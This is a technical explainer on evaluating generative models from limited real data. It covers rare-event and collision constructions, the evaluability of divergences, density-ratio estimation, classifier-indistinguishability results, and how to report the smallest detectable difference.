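Suppose that a group of examples makes up 0.1 percent of the real data and that a model almost never produces it. The chance that 500 real samples contain none of the group is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so most evaluations of this size would miss the fault. The fault's effect on a score depends on the f-divergence. If the model produces the group once in a billion samples, the group adds 0.0005 to the squared Hellinger distance, 0.014 to the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 500 to the Pearson divergence. Almost all of an otherwise good model's Pearson divergence would then come from a group that most test sets of this size don't contain.

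### How common something unseen can be

A group with probability p is absent from all n real samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. So if a group never appears, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on its share of the real data. This bound is about 0.6 percent for 500 samples and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

The 0.6 percent bound holds only for a group chosen before looking at the data. If the real data consist of 1,000 equally common kinds, 500 samples will miss about 606 of them. Each missing kind makes up 0.1 percent of the real distribution, well below the bound, but together they make up 61 percent.

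Generating more samples doesn't compensate for having few real ones. Suppose a group makes up 0.01 percent of ten million generated samples and none of 500 real ones. The model's share is known precisely, but the real share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 percent, so the ratio of real to generated density could be anywhere from 0 to 60.

### Whether any procedure can pick the better model

A better procedure might still be able to tell which of two models is closer to the real distribution. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible with a finite number of real samples. The procedure it considers knows both models' probabilities exactly, so anything impossible for that procedure is also impossible for an evaluator who has only generated samples in place of those probabilities.

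A measure of a model's distance from the real distribution is strongly evaluable if, for any tolerance ε, some finite number of samples is enough to choose between two models so that, with high probability, the chosen model's distance is at most ε greater than the other's. It is weakly evaluable if the chosen model's distance is instead at most c times the other's, plus ε, for some constant c. In both cases, the same number of samples must be enough for every pair of models and every real distribution.

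| Measure | What finite real data can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences | nothing, whatever the constant c |
| Total variation | a choice within a factor of 3, but no smaller factor |
| Largest difference on a class of yes-or-no tests with finite complexity | any precision |
| Difference in the average of one bounded quantity | any precision |

The Rényi divergences here average a power of the density ratio, so large ratios affect them even more than they affect the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

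### The rare-event construction

Aiyer and colleagues prove the negative result for Kullback-Leibler divergence using two models that differ only on two rare outcomes. Model 1 produces the first outcome with probability η·e^(−M) and the second with probability η, while model 2 swaps these probabilities. The real distribution is identical to one of the models, so that model has a divergence of zero and the other has a divergence of about ηM.

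With η = 0.001 and M = 2,000, the wrong model has a divergence of about 2. But 500 real samples contain neither rare outcome 61 percent of the time. When that happens, no procedure can do better than guessing, so any procedure chooses the wrong model at least 30 percent of the time overall. If η is one in a million and M is two million, the divergence is still 2, but the error rate is almost 50 percent. Allowing a factor c doesn't help, because the perfect model's divergence is zero and c times zero is zero.

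These values of M are more realistic than they look, since log-likelihoods of images can differ by thousands. The relative score of Gao, Sun and Su from the previous section, which estimates a difference in Kullback-Leibler divergence, has the same weakness. Suppose 0.1 percent of real images have a log-likelihood 10,000 lower under one model than under the other. These images change the average difference in log-likelihood by 10, but 61 percent of test sets with 500 images include none of them. The standard error computed from a test set without them doesn't reflect them either.

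Even a metric that caps the penalty for large density ratios can be hard to estimate from a finite sample. The coverage profile is the share of real data with a density ratio of at least N, so an enormous ratio counts no more than a ratio of N. Suppose N is 10 and the model produces some outcome 9 percent of the time. If that outcome makes up 90 percent of the real data, its ratio is exactly 10 and the coverage profile is 0.9. If it makes up 89.99 percent, its ratio is just under 10 and the coverage profile is 0. An ordinary test set is too small to distinguish these two cases.

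Aiyer and colleagues show that the coverage profile can be evaluated from samples if no ratio is close to N and no real outcome is too rare, but the sample size they show to be sufficient is large. If N is 10, every ratio differs from N by at least 5, every real outcome has a probability of at least 0.1 percent, and the error rate is 5 percent, their formula gives about 300,000 real samples.

### The collision construction

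A rare event can't dominate total variation, because an event with probability 0.001 contributes at most about 0.001. With an idea Yatracos published in 1985, one comparison is enough to choose between two models so that, apart from sampling error, the chosen model's total variation distance from the real data is at most 3 times that of the better model. Let A be the set of outcomes that model 1 produces more often than model 2. We find the probability of A under each model, then choose the model whose probability is closer to the share of real samples in A. We can approximate A by training a classifier to distinguish the two models' samples, since we can generate as many as we need.

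To see where the factor comes from, suppose there is no sampling error and model 1 is closer to the real distribution, at a total variation distance of t, but the rule chooses model 2. Model 1's probability of A is within t of the real one. Since the rule chose model 2, model 2's probability of A must also be within t of the real one. The models therefore differ by at most 2t on A. A is where they differ most, so the distance between them is at most 2t. Model 2 is then at most t + 2t = 3t from the real distribution. With 500 real samples, sampling error adds at most about 0.09.

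Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, prove that no rule for choosing one of the two models can guarantee a smaller factor. In an example in the style of their proof, the possible outcomes fall into a huge number of kinds, half of them "left" and half "right". The table gives the probability of each kind as a multiple of the average.

| Distribution | Left kinds | Right kinds |
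|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8/9 | 10/9 |
| Model 2 | 10/9 | 8/9 |
| Real data, version 1 | 8/9, but 2 for a random tenth | 10/9, but 0 for a random tenth |
| Real data, version 2 | 10/9, but 0 for a random tenth | 8/9, but 2 for a random tenth |

In version 1, the total variation distance is 0.056 for model 1 and 0.144 for model 2, 2.6 times as large. In version 2, the distances are swapped. The ratio gets closer to 3 as the two models become more alike.

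Half of the real data are on the left in both versions, so the rule above ends in a tie. Nobody knows which kinds are doubled or missing, so a sample in which every kind appears at most once looks the same in either version. Only a repeated kind, or collision, can help tell them apart. With 100 million kinds and 500 samples, the chance of a collision is about 0.1 percent. As in the birthday paradox, collisions become likely when the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of kinds, which is 10,000 here. Measuring the total variation itself takes many more samples, a number roughly proportional to the number of kinds.

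The construction also affects the Hellinger distance. Aiyer and colleagues note that no procedure can guarantee a factor below about 1.12 for this distance, and they leave open what factor is achievable.

### Why a limited set of tests is easier

The collision construction works because total variation covers every possible event, including those made up of millions of scattered kinds. If we choose a limited set of events in advance, we can measure the largest difference among them as precisely as we like. The number of samples needed depends on the set's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its events can divide into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way.

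For a single test, such as whether a face wears a hat, about 740 real samples are enough to estimate the share of real data that passes to within ε = 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. For a class of tests with VC dimension d, the required number grows roughly as d/ε². Linear classifiers on 10 variables have a VC dimension of 11, so they need about 4,400 samples if we ignore constants and logarithms. On an embedding of 2,048 numbers, they need about 820,000 by the same calculation.

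A larger class of tests can detect more kinds of difference but needs more data to be reliable. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the same trade-off for the classifiers used to train GANs. An evaluator who knows which differences matter can therefore test for only those and get much more reliable results from a small test set than an evaluator who tries to detect every difference.

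### What the convergence theorem assumes

The evaluability results allow the real distribution to be anything at all. Xu and colleagues get a more encouraging result by assuming that the density ratio is bounded and smooth. They consider neural networks that minimize the balancing loss and grow with the sample size n. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the square roots of the estimated and true ratios, averaged over the model distribution. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks at least as fast as

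n^(−b/(2b + 1)), where b = 1/(1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d).

Here β_j measures how smooth the ratio is in direction j, roughly the number of derivatives it has in that direction. The number of dimensions d can strongly affect the rate through b, although it does not appear in the rate directly.

If the ratio has a smoothness of 2 in one direction and is almost perfectly smooth in all others, b is about 2. Halving the error then takes about 6 times as much data, however many dimensions there are. If the smoothness is 2 in each of 20 directions, b is 0.1, and halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. The theorem is therefore most useful for a good generator that gets only a few things wrong, such as the earlier face generator whose only fault is the distribution of ages.

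A better estimator would not remove the dependence on dimension when all directions are equally rough. Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, fit a polynomial to the ratio near each point. Their error shrinks at the best possible rate, which depends on the size of the smaller sample and matches the rate in the equally rough case above without the logarithmic factor. They require only the ratio to be smooth, and their theorem covers cases in which the two densities are too irregular to estimate consistently. This supports the earlier argument that a ratio can be easier to estimate than a density.

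Xu and colleagues' theorem for the ordinary ratio requires the ratio to have an upper bound and a lower bound above zero. This excludes the five-category model, which never produces D but does produce E, a category absent from the real data. The relative density ratio can't exceed 2, so the theorem no longer has to assume an upper bound. The theorem still requires the lower bound, so it allows a model to miss real data but not to produce things that never occur. The smoothness assumption remains, as does the assumption that training finds the best network of the given size, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

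### Why the two results are compatible

The convergence theorem's assumptions rule out both constructions. In the rare-event construction, the density ratio reaches e^M, and M must grow as the event gets rarer. If the ratio could never exceed 1,000, an event with probability 0.001 would add at most 0.007 to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the collision construction, the ratio jumps up and down across millions of kinds with no discernible pattern, so it is not smooth. When the ratio is smooth enough for the number of dimensions, Holzmann and Meister can even estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, like the error of an ordinary average.

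The theorems also measure error differently. If the true ratio is a million for the group that makes up 0.1 percent of the real data, estimating it as 1 adds only about 0.001 to the squared error in Xu and colleagues' measure. An estimate can therefore be accurate by this measure but badly wrong about a rare group.

An evaluator cannot confirm from the samples that the density ratio is bounded and smooth. If five hundred real samples include none from a rare group, they look the same whether the group doesn't exist or has a ratio of a million. The evaluator has to base those assumptions on something else, such as knowledge of how the data arise or how the model works.

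### Differences that no practical classifier can find

Some differences would remain hidden even with unlimited data because finding them takes too much computation. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a model can merely repeat a finite list of real samples and still no neural network of a given size can reliably distinguish its output from the real distribution. The list needs about k/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where k is the number of parameters in the network and ε is the largest advantage any such network can have. For a million parameters and an advantage of 0.1, this is about 100 million images, which would still leave out almost all possible photographs.

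*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) looked for this effect by training GANs with increasingly large classifiers. The variety of their images grew almost in proportion to the size of the classifier before levelling off. Variety was measured by counting duplicates among generated images, a method based on the birthday paradox. With the two smallest classifiers, a batch of 400 images had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. If a model produced all its images equally often, it could have no more than about 115,000 distinct images for duplicates to be this likely. Real samples are limited, but an evaluator can generate as many images as this check needs.

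*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result using pseudorandom generators from cryptography. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. If it turns 100 random bits into 200, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. If the real data are truly random strings, the density ratio is infinite for almost all of them and the total variation is almost 1, yet every efficient classifier does barely better than chance at telling real strings from generated ones.

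Chen and colleagues extend this to continuous data and to a wide range of real distributions. They show that a small neural network can generate data whose distribution is far from the real one, even though no network of polynomial size can tell the two apart. The proof assumes that a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists, as cryptographers widely believe. In an experiment with one candidate pseudorandom generator, a network trained in the standard way could not distinguish its output from random data.

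These proofs don't show that ordinary training produces such a model, and training can remove the differences that classifiers of a certain size would find. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows this for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a small network can examine k tokens at a time, and the rate at which it flags generated passages exceeds the rate for real ones by a. Making the flagged passages less likely would then lower the model's loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. If making the model slightly larger no longer lowers its loss by that much, no such network exists.

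The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for the model's size, and its bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with k. It still suggests that an evaluator should look at longer passages or use a larger or different classifier, rather than repeat a comparison that training has already made uninformative.

### Reporting the smallest detectable difference

A finding of "no difference" means that the procedure found no difference large enough to detect with the number of real samples it used. For the finding to be informative, the evaluator has to report how large a difference the procedure could have detected. One way to measure this is to plant known differences, as in the checks described earlier.

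Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, turn this into a single number, the critical deformation. They compute it as follows:

1. Compare many pairs of samples from the reference distribution, and find the value that the test statistic exceeds in only 5 percent of cases.
2. Deform the reference distribution by an adjustable amount, for example by shifting its mean, and run the test 100 times.
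3. Increase or decrease the deformation until the average test statistic equals the value from step 1.

At this deformation, the test detects the difference only about half the time. Grossi and colleagues also report an upper limit, the deformation at which the statistic's average minus one standard deviation equals the value from step 1. If the statistic is roughly normal, the test detects this larger deformation about 84 percent of the time, so the upper limit is the better one to quote. When only a fixed data set is available, they resample it with replacement, which can cause the false alarms from duplicates described earlier.

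A natural figure to report for a density ratio is the smallest shortfall detectable in a group of a given size. Each entry in the table is the smallest density ratio that an exact binomial test, with a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, would detect at least 80 percent of the time. The table assumes that the evaluator chose the group in advance and knows the model's share from unlimited generated samples.

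| Group's share of real data | 500 real samples | 5,000 real samples | 50,000 real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 8 | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.1% | none | 8 | 1.6 |

With 500 real samples, no density ratio is large enough to detect reliably for a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, because 61 percent of test sets contain no examples of the group. Detection is even harder if the evaluator has to search for the group or estimate the group's share of the model's output from a small sample.

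General tests can be far less sensitive than one designed for a known difference. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) used artificial data to compare several general tests with a likelihood-ratio test, which uses the exact densities of both distributions. The likelihood-ratio test could detect shifts in the mean at least ten times smaller than the best general test could, and changes in variance at least ten times and often a hundred times smaller. The ranking of the general tests depended on the data, so a limit found for one kind of difference may not apply to another.

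A report of a negative result should state which differences the test could have detected. An evaluator with 5,000 held-out records could write that the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that produced a chosen group at less than five eighths of its real rate, if that group makes up 1 percent of the real data. The evaluator could add that the test would probably have missed a model that produced a group at half its real rate, if that group makes up only 0.1 percent.
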